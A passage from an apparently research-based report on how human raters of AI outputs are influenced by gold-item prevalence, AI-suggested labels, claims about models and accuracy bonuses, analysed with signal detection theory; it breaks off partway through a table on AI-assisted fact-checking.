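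Averaging these estimates caused the problem. Suppose two people would each have said 20% before seeing the image, and each says 40% after noticing something different about it. Each has seen evidence that multiplies the odds of a blast by 2.67. Together, the evidence raises the odds from 1:4 to about 1.8:1, a probability of 64%, but the average of their estimates is still 40%. The crowd's averages were too low in the same way. About three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts.

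Correcting the average as well brought misses down to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. These rates correspond to a d' of about 3.2, more than twice a single contestant's. The nine answers together already separated blasts from other cells very well, and most of the misses had come from a misplaced cut-off. Other ways of combining labels may need a correction in the opposite direction. Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, found that majority votes give underconfident probabilities, while statistical models that infer the true label give overconfident ones.

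Balanced gold items complicate the correction, because a probability that is right for them is too high for a stream with fewer blasts. If the share of blasts falls from 50% to 20%, the odds fall by a factor of four, which can be corrected by subtracting ln 4, or 1.39, from the log-odds. An estimate of 80% then becomes 50%, and 50% becomes 20%. Rosenman and Olivella (2021), in *Recalibration of Predictive Models as Approximate Probabilistic Updates*, study a similar shift that makes predictions add up to a known total, and show that it closely approximates the exact Bayesian answer, but a labelling project may know the total only roughly. Epping and colleagues fitted their correction to the gold items without adjusting for the share of blasts. In the balanced groups, the labels with a corrected average were still the best calibrated, probably because the crowd was unsure about few images.

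### Classifiers trained on the labels

The team trained image classifiers on each kind of label and tested them against the true answers on images left out of training. The classifiers mostly reproduced the labels' pattern of errors. Those trained on labels from the 20% groups missed more blasts than those from the balanced groups, and raised slightly fewer false alarms. Within the 20% groups, stated probabilities led to fewer misses than yes/no answers, and labels with a corrected average led to the fewest.

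With yes/no answers and gold items at 20%, the labels missed 28% of the blasts, while the classifiers trained on them missed 24%. A classifier can recognize a blast that the crowd missed if that blast resembles others the crowd caught. But for every kind of label, the classifiers' probabilities were less well calibrated than the labels. A project that needs trustworthy probabilities would therefore have to check the trained model as well as the labels.

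### Odds, prizes and practice

Changing the gold items changed the prize incentives as well as the feedback. A contestant in the yes/no group who always said "no" would score 80% when 20% of the gold items were blasts, but only 50% when half were. People may have lowered their thresholds because they thought blasts were common, because they wanted to climb the leaderboard, or both. They also saw about 33 gold blasts in every 200 images instead of 13, which gave them more practice at recognizing blasts.

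Another group of raters could help separate these causes. If blasts still made up 20% of this group's gold items, but raters lost four times as many points for missing a blast as for a false alarm, their best threshold would be the same as with balanced gold items. In laboratory experiments, people have usually moved their thresholds less in response to points than to odds, so this group would probably shift less than raters given balanced gold items.

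There is some evidence that the mix can matter without prizes. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a letter T or O among similar shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a target. When the team mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained one, students found 74% of the targets in the ordinary displays, up from 69%. The students took part for course credit, and the benefit did not clearly depend on feedback about the extra displays. But they could notice that targets had become common without being told, because identifying a T is more clear-cut than judging a blood cell or a long answer.

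### Streams where harmful outputs are rare

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Harmful outputs from a well-trained model may be about as rare. If only 1% of gold items were harmful, about half of all raters would see none in their first 67 gold items, and the project could learn almost nothing about what those raters miss. At the same 1% rate, a rater with a d' of 1.5 who used the threshold that maximises overall accuracy would miss 99% of the harmful outputs. A project that wants to find these outputs therefore has good reason to include a higher proportion of harmful items in its gold set than in the stream.

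This doesn't make individual flags reliable. Suppose balanced gold items lead the same rater to use a threshold of 0.75 on 10,000 outputs, 100 of them harmful. The rater catches 77 of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags about 2,240 others, so 3% of the flags are right. If a group of nine could match the DiagnosUs crowd's final error rates, it would catch 91 and wrongly flag about 300, and 23% of its flags would be right. This would take nine times as many judgements, and the project would still need a second review of the flagged outputs.

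Balanced gold items also mislead raters about how common each kind of item is in the stream. Raters who discover this may stop trusting the feedback, and a project that uses their flag rate to estimate how often the model misbehaves will get a number that is far too high. Epping and colleagues recommend using two sets of gold items, one chosen to train raters and another, in the same proportions as the stream, to measure their performance.

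The choice of harmful examples matters as well as their number. In Becker and colleagues' last experiment, 80% of the extra displays contained the same one of the two letters. Students found that letter more often in the ordinary displays (79%, up from 71%), but did not clearly improve at finding the other. Similarly, raters whose harmful gold items are mostly instructions for making weapons may improve little at noticing dangerous medical advice.

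Specialists can say whether a cell is a blast, but whether a reply is harmful often depends on how someone interprets a policy. A correction fitted to gold items makes raters' answers match the interpretation of whoever labelled those items, including any mistakes in it.

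## Suggested answers, advance claims and other anchors

Gold items influence how a rater treats a whole stream of outputs. Raters may also see information about the particular output they are rating, such as a label suggested by an AI, the average of earlier raters' scores, or the name of the model that wrote the answer. People's judgements tend to shift towards what such information suggests. Psychologists call this shift anchoring, and the information an anchor, when the shift is larger than the information justifies.

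A rater who moves towards someone else's answer may be right to do so, because combining two opinions is often more accurate than relying on one. We can call the movement anchoring only if we know how far the rater should have moved.

### How far a rater should move

Suppose a rater scores answers out of 100 and is typically off by 10 points, while the suggested scores are typically off by 20. If neither leans high or low and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination gives the suggestion a weight of

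w = (own error)² / [ (own error)² + (suggestion's error)² ] = 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2

If a rater's own score is 50 and the suggestion is 80, the rater should therefore answer 56. An answer of 65 gives the suggestion a weight of 0.5, which would be right only if the suggestion were as accurate as the rater.

A project can measure how much weight raters give a suggestion by showing half of them a suggestion of 40 and the other half a suggestion of 80 for the same answers. If the two groups' average scores end up 20 points apart, the weight is 20/40, or 0.5. The project can then use gold items to measure how accurate the raters and the usual suggestions are, and so work out what the weight should be. If the suggestion is a random number, the right weight is zero and any movement toward it is anchoring.

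For yes/no labels, a suggestion works like information about prevalence. Take a rater with a d' of 1.5 in a batch where half the outputs are flawed, and an AI tool that is right 80% of the time about both kinds of output. When the tool passes an output, the odds of a flaw fall to 1:4, and the rater's best threshold rises from 0.75 to 1.67. When the tool flags one, the best threshold falls to −0.17. If the rater's measured thresholds are 2.21 and −0.71 instead, the rater is treating the tool as if it were right 90% of the time. The general formula is

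ln(implied odds that the tool is right) = d' × (threshold after "fine" − threshold after "flawed") / 2

This rater misses 76% of the flaws in outputs that the tool has passed. A rater who trusted the tool exactly as much as its accuracy warranted would still miss 57% of them, compared with 23% without the tool. A high miss rate on these outputs therefore does not prove anchoring.

The same problem affects studies of experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, both unaided and with advice from an AI. In their final estimates, they gave the AI's figure a weight of about a half, slightly less than they gave their own. They moved towards it whether it was better or worse than their unaided estimate. A pathologist cannot know in advance which images the AI has got wrong, and a weight of a half is right if the AI is about as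 accurate as the pathologist, so this movement is not clear evidence of bias. They moved further towards the AI's figure under time pressure, but a hurried pathologist's own judgement may also deserve less weight.

On a subjective task, nobody can say exactly how accurate a suggestion is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports anchoring among crowdworkers who saw a language model's suggested labels on a deliberately ambiguous task. Even if workers had good reasons to defer, their labels would partly reflect the model's suggestions, which is a problem for a developer who wants to know what people think.

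### Checking an AI's suggestions

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a suggested figure for one year and one category, and judged whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the suggestions by hand so that they could control the errors. Participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies, and received £1.95 for the task.

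The team randomly varied the accuracy of the early suggestions, the work needed to reject a suggestion, and the pay. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while others also had to enter the correct figure. The team offered half of the participants a bonus of £0.75 for finishing among the most accurate 10%. It then measured performance on the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were correct. The team calls accepting a wrong suggestion undercorrection (a miss) and rejecting a correct one overcorrection (a false alarm).

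People whose first three suggestions were wrong treated the next seven much like people whose first three were right. This is reassuring for anyone worried that first impressions stick, but it also means that participants ignored useful evidence. Under a standard rule for estimating an unknown proportion, someone with no prior idea of the AI's quality should put the chance that the next suggestion is right at 20% after three wrong ones and 80% after three right ones.

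Beck and colleagues suggest that participants either already held firm beliefs about AI or judged each table on its own. Having to notice the early errors for themselves may also have mattered. Similarly, in Wolfe's melanoma contests, people carried over what they had learned about the mix of images only when the contest had given them feedback.

Requiring people to do the extra work of entering the correct figure led them to reject fewer suggestions, so they had more misses and fewer false alarms. They were slightly more accurate in a simple comparison (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared when the team controlled for other participant characteristics.

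The threshold formula predicts this if rejecting a suggestion carries a small penalty of its own. Suppose the rater loses one unit for each miss or false alarm and a tenth of a unit for entering a figure after a rejection. The rater should reject a suggestion only when the odds that it is wrong exceed 1.1/0.9, or 1.22. With a d' of 1.5 and equal numbers of right and wrong suggestions, the best threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.88. Misses increase from 23% to 27% and false alarms fall from 23% to 19%, while accuracy stays at 77%. Checking only accuracy would not reveal the change. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones. The same concern applies to any project that requires a written reason only when raters disagree with a suggestion.

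Attitudes to AI mattered more than the early suggestions or the bonus. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view of AI rejected fewer correct suggestions, but they also missed more errors and were less accurate.

Four of the seven suggestions were wrong, which favoured sceptics, so the result does not show that sceptics make better raters in general. Suppose a sceptic misses 30% of wrong suggestions and rejects 35% of right ones, while an enthusiast misses 40% and rejects 25%. Their d' is almost the same. With four of seven suggestions wrong, as in the experiment, the sceptic would be 68% accurate and the enthusiast 66%. If only a tenth were wrong, the sceptic would be 66% accurate and the enthusiast 74%.

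The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy or on either kind of error. It was a weak incentive, since a participant with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence, about 4% of the basic pay. It also rewarded overall accuracy, which gave people a reason to try harder but no particular reason to become stricter or more lenient. Participants may already have been trying hard enough, since they caught 82% of errors such as a mistyped digit but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules about which emissions count.

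Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without them or how strongly the suggestions anchored them. It tests what changes people's reliance on suggestions. Beck and colleagues also warn that agreement between raters can be a misleading measure of the quality of suggested labels, because raters who see the same suggestion may all make the same mistake.

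### What people hear about a model before they use it

A claim about a model can influence a rater before the rater sees any output. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each use one of six language models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Participants first saw a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they were about to use for a third of them, a better model from the same family for another third (the "oversold" group), and a worse one for the rest (the "undersold" group). Someone in the oversold group who was using GPT-3.5, for example, might believe it was GPT-5.

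The participants, also from Prolific, earned $12.50 an hour. They worked with the model to recreate a picture, write a message to an employer and invent funny phrases to fit sets of initials. The best entry in each task won $10, but nobody earned more for rating the model accurately.

| Rating before use | Oversold | Accurate description | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |
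| Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |

After the three tasks, the oversold group's ratings had fallen and the undersold group's had risen, but Morabito and colleagues report that the oversold group's were still higher. Only the bottom and middle models could be oversold, and only the middle and top ones undersold, so the undersold group had used better models on average and would have given higher ratings if ratings had followed capability.

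People who had used a more capable model produced better work, as scored by GPT-5 against a list of criteria, whatever the page had told them. But these scores did not predict how much a person's opinion of the model changed. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the work went with a change of −0.01 standard deviations in the usefulness rating and 0.11 in the intelligence rating, neither distinguishable from zero. A one-standard-deviation increase in how well the model had met the person's expectations went with changes of 0.47 and 0.50.

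This is weaker evidence than the paper's title suggests. The analysis uses changes in ratings, and someone who expected a good model and got one has no reason to change their ratings. The quality scores were also noisy, and such noise hides real relationships. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with those of human judges, who agreed with one another no better.

The gap before use was not anchoring either, because participants had no reason to doubt the page, and GPT-5 really is better than GPT-3.5. It was also reasonable for them to give the description some weight after three short tasks. But a false claim that raters sensibly believe distorts a developer's ratings as much as an anchor does. Paying raters to be more careful would not necessarily help, because careful raters would use the claim too. Hiding the model's name would help if raters cannot guess it from the output.

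The participants rated a model they had used rather than comparing pairs of outputs. In a comparison between two models, a claim about one of them would still affect the result if the rater knew which model produced each output. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if a model's reputation added half a point to its output's score, raters would choose that output over an equally good one 62% of the time.

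### A starting point with no information

A cleaner test of anchoring needs a suggestion that everyone knows is worthless. In the University of Liverpool working paper *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings*, Oezcelik and Tolksdorf (2023) ran such a test online with 246 people from a Berlin participant pool. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw part of a slider marked as the range that contained a product's true quality. Every point in the range was equally likely to be the true one, so the best rating was always the middle. Pay was based on one randomly chosen round and rose by one cent for each pixel closer the rating was to the true quality. Participants got no feedback between rounds and earned €14 on average.

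Some participants started with no suggested rating. Others started with a suggestion at the top or bottom end of the slider, always outside the range. In a fourth group, the suggestion was the average rating that the participant's group of five had given in the previous round. That average was also irrelevant, because each round's range was drawn independently. A control group had to place the slider in the middle of the range, with no mention of quality.

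| Condition | Average distance above the middle, as a share of the range |
|---|---|
| Slider task without ratings | 0.1% |
| Rating, no suggestion | 2.7% |
| Rating, suggestion at the top | 5.8% |
| Rating, suggestion at the bottom | 4.9% |
| Rating, group's previous average | 6.9% |

The top suggestion and the group average both raised ratings significantly compared with no suggestion, but the bottom suggestion did not lower them. The control group, which saw no suggestion, also rated a little too generously, although its task was easier because the target was always exactly in the middle.

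Oezcelik and Tolksdorf also estimated the weight that participants gave to the group average. For every 100 pixels between the group average and the best answer, ratings moved about 8 pixels towards the average, a weight of 0.08. The correct weight was zero. The weight was about 0.10 when the average was above the best answer, and too small to distinguish from zero when the average was below it.

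Participants found the group average more helpful and informative than the fixed suggestions. The top suggestion still raised ratings, even though 33 of the 49 people who saw it gave it the lowest possible trust score. Its effect seemed to shrink in the second half of the experiment, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The experiment shows that anchoring can persist when raters are paid for accuracy. It doesn't show whether the pay reduced anchoring, because all the groups had the same incentive. The pay also did little to discourage small errors. If the range is W pixels wide and a rating is off-centre by a share δ of that width, its expected distance from the true quality is W(1/4 + δ²). For a range of 200 pixels, a rating that is 6% off-centre adds only 0.7 pixels to the expected error, which costs the rater less than a cent.

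### Whether money removes anchoring

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would avoid anchoring and other errors if much more money was at stake. They recruited 1,236 university students in Nairobi and randomly offered each either about $1.30 or about $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus was more than the median participant's monthly income.

The team wanted an anchor that was obviously random, so they used the last digit of each student's phone number and the student's year of birth to generate a number close to either 20 or 80. Students then answered questions such as whether light takes more or less than that many minutes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and gave their own estimate between 0 and 100. They could win the bonus if their estimate was within two of the right answer.

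Other students worked on problems that test base-rate neglect, the tendency to ignore how common something is. In one problem, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is 7.8%, but most people give a much higher figure. Some students were given the problem in percentages, and others were given numbers of women and a diagram.

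| Task | Seconds per question, standard → very high pay | Result, standard → very high pay |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 98 → 121 | Weight on the anchor: 0.49 → 0.51 |
| Base rates as percentages | 303 → 445 | Correct: 11% → 8% |
| Base rates as numbers | 369 → 560 | Correct: 25% → 33% |

The higher pay made students spend significantly longer on every task, but none of the changes in the results was statistically significant. The anchor had a weight of about a half under either bonus, so students who drew the high anchor gave estimates around 30 points higher than those who drew the low one. Given the margin of error, higher pay could still have had a moderate benefit, reducing the weight from 0.49 to about 0.35.

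For base-rate neglect, the data rule out an improvement of more than 4 percentage points when the problem used percentages, but an improvement of up to 18 points remains possible when it used numbers. Money may therefore help somewhat when people already have a clear picture of the problem. The only significant improvement was on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, where students can find the mistake by stopping to check. Enke and colleagues conclude that for many biases, people lack the right way of looking at the problem, and that trying harder does not easily help them find it.

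Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010), in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment*, offer a more specific explanation for anchoring. People who want to be more accurate have to know which way to adjust their estimate. Suppose you see the figure 500,000 and then guess that a buffalo has 520,000 hairs. If someone then offers you money for accuracy, you may worry that you went too far, or in the wrong direction, and move back towards the anchor. In their experiments, a stronger motive to be accurate moved people's estimates further from the anchor only when they were sure of the direction. Few of the students in Nairobi can have known whether the right answer for Jupiter was above or below their number.

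Broader evidence, though not entirely consistent, also suggests that pay does little to reduce anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large anchoring effect overall and some evidence that it was smaller in studies with incentives. But those studies may differ from the rest in many other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* instead varied the conditions in new experiments with 1,968 people, and found that incentives had little or no effect, as did telling people which way to adjust. The latter result counts somewhat against Simmons and colleagues' explanation. Maniadis reports a meta-analysis of 53 studies of how much people would pay or accept for something, in which financial incentives also made no discernible difference.

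The new experiments also found that people moved less towards less informative anchors, and that those who felt they knew more about the subject moved less. People therefore take some account of how useful a number is, which may be one reason why the weight was 0.08 on the slider, where participants could see the range, and about 0.5 for estimates about Jupiter. Raters are probably most influenced by anchors on the outputs they find hardest to judge, where a developer has the most to gain from an independent opinion.

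A project can protect a rater's own opinion by asking for an answer before showing the suggestion, then storing both that answer and the final one. Raters may still change their answers after seeing the suggestion, but the project keeps a label that the suggestion did not influence and can calculate how much each rater's answer changed.

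## Experiments that compare information with money

Very high pay made students in Nairobi work longer, but they relied on a random number just as much. Money may help raters more when they know how to do a task but need a reason to try harder, while raters who don't know how may need information. Some experiments compare the two by giving some raters information and others money.

Participants in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2024) judged from photographs whether a wheelchair user could get into a building. Participants in *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science* (Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues, 2022) and *How different incentives reduce scientific misinformation online* (Ronzani, Panizza and colleagues, 2024) judged whether the content of Facebook-style science posts was scientifically valid. Participants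 in *Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021) tried to tell authentic videos from deepfakes, which are videos altered by AI. All the participants came from Prolific, and the items in each experiment were split evenly between the two categories.

The table shows how many percentage points each measure added to the share of correct answers.

| Experiment | Information | Gain | Bonus on top of base pay | Gain |
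|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laux and colleagues | Clear rules instead of a vague standard | 10.7 | £3 on £4.50 | 1.9 |
| Panizza and colleagues | Fact-checking tips | 1.6 | £0.70 on £0.70 | 6.6 |
| Ronzani and colleagues | Earlier raters' success rate | 3.9 | £0.70 on £0.70 | 9.3 |
| Köbis and colleagues | A warning about the harm deepfakes do | 1.4 | £3 on £2.50 | 0.8 |

### Clear rules for annotating images

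Laux and colleagues gave 307 people the same 100 photographs and varied both the instructions and the pay. A third received a vague standard that wheelchair users must be able to get in without another person's help. Another third received detailed rules based on German building codes: an entrance must have no steps, a doorstep or kerb can be up to 2 cm high, and a ramp must have a handrail. The rest received these rules without the 2 cm limit or the handrail requirement. Half of the participants could also earn the £3 bonus if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right.

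Accuracy was 75% under the standard, 77% under the incomplete rules and 86% under the full rules, so most of the benefit came from the two details that the incomplete rules left out.

Annotators missed 40% of the barriers under the standard and 24% under the full rules. The false-alarm rate also fell, from between 10% and 14% to about 5%. These rates correspond to a d' of roughly 1.4 under the standard and 2.4 under the rules. The threshold, measured from the midpoint, was close to 0.5 in both cases. The rules therefore made annotators much better at telling entrances with barriers from those without, but they were still too ready to call an entrance barrier-free.

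Part of this gain in sensitivity comes from the scoring, because the researchers marked everyone's answers against the full rules. Someone working under the standard could sensibly decide that a gentle ramp without a handrail is accessible and be marked wrong. Laux and colleagues reply that people who had the rules still made mistakes, and that differing interpretations of accessibility are undesirable anyway. That is a good answer for a developer with a fixed policy on harmful outputs, but a weaker one for a developer who wants to learn what people prefer, because detailed rules would replace the raters' opinions with the developer's.

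The bonus made people spend 27% longer on each image, 3.14 seconds instead of 2.47, and raised accuracy by about two points. The gain was also about two points among people with the full rules, so there is little sign that the bonus helped more when people knew what to look for, even though the gain was statistically significant only in that group. People who took longer were more accurate under the full rules but not under the other instructions, though people who choose to take longer may differ in other ways.

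The rules also took less time to use than the bonus, adding about 0.4 seconds per image compared with 0.7, and required no extra payments. They only need to be written once.

Annotators became more accurate as they worked through the photographs, mainly because they got better at recognizing barrier-free entrances. If false alarms fall while misses stay the same, sensitivity and the threshold have both risen. Someone tracking only overall accuracy would see the raters improve without noticing that they still missed as many barriers as before.

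### Messages, tips and bonuses for judging science posts

In the experiment by Ronzani and colleagues, 3,999 UK residents each rated a single post from 1 (definitely invalid) to 6 (definitely valid). They received £0.70 for about four minutes' work, or roughly £11.20 an hour, and could look things up. The posts came from little-known sources, and the team chose valid and invalid ones that seemed about equally plausible.

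One group first read that around seven in ten earlier participants had answered correctly, and was then asked, "What about you?" Another group read that later participants would see and use its ratings. A third would get double the fee for answers on the correct half of the scale. The shares of correct answers and the median times come from the study's supplementary analyses.

| Group | Correct | Median time |
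|---|---|---|
| No message or bonus | 61.2% | 32 seconds |
| Rating will inform others | 63.2% | 35 seconds |
| Earlier raters' success rate | 65.1% | 35 seconds |
| Bonus | 70.5% | 42 seconds |

The success rate significantly improved accuracy on the six-point scale, but its effect on the share of correct answers could be due to chance. Telling people that others would rely on their rating had no significant effect on the six-point scale.

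Only the bonus led significantly more people to consult outside sources, an increase of about four percentage points. This explains little of the improvement. People who consulted outside sources scored 0.54 points higher on the six-point scale. Even if doing so caused that whole difference, the increase would raise the average by only 0.02 points, while the bonus raised it by 0.35. Most of the gain probably came from people reading the post more carefully.

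The published figures combine valid and invalid posts, so we can't calculate misses and false alarms. Still, a shifted threshold probably doesn't explain the whole difference in accuracy. If the bonus group had no bias toward accepting or rejecting posts, its accuracy corresponds to a d' of 1.08. With the same d', the group without a bonus would have been 61% accurate only if it accepted about 73% of the invalid posts and rejected 5% of the valid ones. That would be a very strong bias toward accepting posts, given that they were chosen to look equally plausible.

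Ronzani and colleagues doubt that platforms could pay for accuracy on a large scale, because somebody would first have to establish the right answers. Where the answers are known, the bonus compares well with hiring more raters. It raised the average cost of a rating by 49p, to £1.19. Three raters without a bonus would cost £2.10, and if their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right 67% of the time. Matching the accuracy of one rater with a bonus would take five raters without one, at £3.50.

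The message about earlier raters gave people a target but no method for reaching it. Panizza and colleagues had provided one in an earlier experiment with 3,003 participants and the same pay. One group saw a pop-up with tips from professional fact-checkers, such as searching for what other websites say about a claim and looking beyond the first few results. A second group was offered the bonus, a third got both, and a fourth got neither.

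The tips led more people to use these techniques than the bonus did, even after the team excluded people who said they had searched but had never left the page. Yet the tips improved accuracy less than a quarter as much as the bonus did. The team suggests that a short pop-up, which people read for about 11 seconds, may be too little to teach the skill. People given both the tips and the bonus answered 72.9% of questions correctly, compared with 64.6% for people given neither. This gain of 8.3 percentage points is almost exactly the sum of the two separate gains, so neither made the other more effective.

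In the same paper's first experiment, with 2,384 people and a different set of posts, the bonus also led people to give more extreme ratings. The probability of a correct "definitely" answer rose by about four points, while the share of correct answers rose only from 78.2% to 80.1%, which could be chance. The bonus depended only on choosing the correct half of the scale, but participants didn't know this. Raters who grade the strength of a preference might likewise choose "much better" more often if they suspect that a bonus depends on it, and a reward model that uses those grades would then learn from exaggerated preferences.

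The name of a source mattered more than this bonus did. Two posts described the same scientific article in similar words, one from BBC News and the other from the *Daily Mail*. About 91% of people correctly rated the BBC post as valid, compared with 77% for the *Daily Mail* post. Trust in the BBC helped here because the content was valid, but if the content had been false, the same trust would have led more people to miss that it was false.

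### Deepfakes and the lean towards "authentic"

Köbis and colleagues showed 210 people 16 videos of about ten seconds each. Every video had an authentic version and a fake one, and each participant saw eight of each. The instructions gave the chance of a fake as 50%, and participants had to answer comprehension questions correctly before they could start, so they knew the true share of fakes.

A control group of 74 participants did only the task. Another 64 first read a text about the harmful consequences of deepfakes and had to answer a question about it. The remaining 72 would receive £3 if one randomly chosen answer was right. The team reports how many answers in each group were correct and how many were "authentic", from which we can calculate the error rates. The d' and threshold values, the latter measured from the midpoint, come from the paper's supplement.

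| Group | Correct answers out of 16 | Fakes missed | Authentic videos called fake | d' | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 9.11 | 62% | 24% | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Warning | 9.34 | 57% | 26% | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Bonus | 9.24 | 60% | 24% | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Participants in all three groups usually answered "authentic" (67% of the time). The warned group called slightly more videos fake, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

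Köbis and colleagues conclude that people did poorly at spotting deepfakes because they lacked ability rather than motivation. More than three quarters of participants rated their motivation at 6 or 7 out of 7, with no clear difference between groups, so a bonus had little room to increase it. Participants also seemed unaware of how badly they were doing. On average, they put their chance of being right at about 78%, but they were right 58% of the time.

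The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from pay. Its margin of error runs from a loss of about 3 percentage points in accuracy to a gain of between 4 and 5. That range includes the two-point gain that Laux and colleagues found, but not the nine-point gain from the science posts.

People may have leaned towards "authentic", despite knowing that half the videos were fake, because they had difficulty setting aside the world outside the experiment, where most videos are real, as Köbis and colleagues suggest. Under the threshold formula, a small difference in beliefs or values is enough to produce a lean of this size when d' is as low as 0.48. An ideal rater would show it if they believed that 56% of the videos were authentic, or if they accepted the 50% figure but thought a false accusation about 1.3 times as bad as a miss.

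The bonus also gave people little reason to correct the lean. Without it, and with the same sensitivity, average accuracy would rise from 57.6% to 59.6%, adding 6p to the expected bonus, while misses would fall from 60% to about 40%. A developer who cares about misses would therefore need to pay specifically for catching fakes, or give feedback on them.

These results are weak evidence of how well people detect deepfakes in general. The team drew its videos from a collection of those hardest for AI classifiers. *Is this real?* (2026) reports that average human accuracy in studies of deepfake videos ranges from 58% to 89%, and the 2021 figure is at the bottom of that range.

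### What each answer was worth

The bonuses differed more per correct answer than in total. A correct answer about a science post earned 70p, because each person gave only one answer. Each extra correct answer about a video added 19p to the expected bonus. For someone annotating entrances with 75% accuracy, one more correct answer in 100 added about 9p, because it raised the chance of winning £3 by roughly three percentage points. The prize in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues did not improve accuracy, and was worth 7.5p in total on average.

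The largest gains therefore came in the task where the most money depended on a single answer. But extra thought was also most likely to help in this task, because a reader can reread a doubtful claim or look it up, while rewatching a well-made deepfake may reveal nothing. An experiment would have to vary the bonus within a single task to separate the two explanations.

The kinds of information differed just as much. The rules for entrances defined what the researchers would count as correct, and they had by far the largest effect. The tips described how to check, the success rate showed how others had done, and the warning gave a reason to care, but none of these three settled the right answer in doubtful cases. A developer deciding between clearer guidelines and a bonus could start by examining the raters' errors. If careful raters disagree about the same kinds of output, the guidelines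 are probably unclear, and paying raters to be more careful is unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

### Asking raters to think about their peers

In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) had online workers answer questions about a website's content under social, financial and mixed incentive schemes. Accuracy improved most when workers were asked to think about how their peers would answer and their pay depended on those answers. Most of the other schemes had weak effects.

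Thinking about other people's answers may help a rater notice an unusual reading of the question, and the money gives the rater a reason to take the exercise seriously. The successful schemes used both, so their results don't show how much either would have achieved alone. The message in Ronzani and colleagues' experiment also mentioned other raters, but it gave only their success rate and didn't ask participants to imagine their answers.

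This approach could also move raters' thresholds closer together, which helps if the usual threshold is right. If most raters miss a certain kind of flaw, a rater who notices it but expects the others to pass the output has a reason to pass it too. Overall accuracy could still rise while the few raters who caught rare flaws stopped reporting them.

### Preference pairs

No published experiment seems to have varied both information and pay among people who compare pairs of model outputs. The closest experiments vary only the information or the test questions.

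In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) had people compare pairs of short routes taken by a vehicle in a simple game. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. One route can have earned more points so far while the other shows better decisions, so which one a rater prefers depends on what they think "better" means. The team tried to get people to judge by one of these standards without changing what they valued in the game.

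Showing people the relevant score for each route, or training them to apply the chosen standard, brought their preferences close to that standard. However, training in one of the standards did not carry over to a new game, perhaps because the work was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some cases. The team expects the choice of standard to matter less for single replies from a language model than for long sequences of decisions.

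Still, the experiment illustrates how information that favours neither option can change which one a rater chooses, by changing the rater's idea of "better". If a rater has the wrong idea, a bonus could make them apply it more carefully.

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* compared two kinds of gold item in a test with 90 annotators and real preference pairs. Each annotator judged seven ordinary pairs and two gold ones. Everyone could earn a bonus by getting the gold items right, so the test cannot measure the bonus's effect.

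A direct comparison would need four groups, with clear or vague guidelines and with or without a bonus, all judging pairs whose better output is known. It would also need a separate harm flag or a tie option to reveal changes in strictness. If raters chose the better output 80% of the time, detecting a two-percentage-point gain like the one Laux and colleagues found would take about 6,000 independent judgements on each side of the comparison.

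## Accuracy bonuses for raters who work with AI help

A rater who works with an AI assistant can try to earn an accuracy bonus by checking the assistant's answer or by copying it. Copying takes less effort and pays well if the assistant is usually right. Beck and colleagues offered a small bonus that did not improve accuracy, but other experiments have offered more money or tied the bonus to individual answers.

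### Checking facts with an AI assistant

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had raters from Prolific judge whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were factually accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from real conversations, and trained fact-checkers supplied the correct labels. The raters earned an hourly rate and could search the web.

The team, most of them at Google DeepMind, also trained an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement between runs as the fact-checker's confidence. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for a single rater. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better. The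 results below are for these 280 sentences, where a developer has the most to gain from human judgement.

Ten groups of about 70 raters saw different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often three of the groups were right.

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
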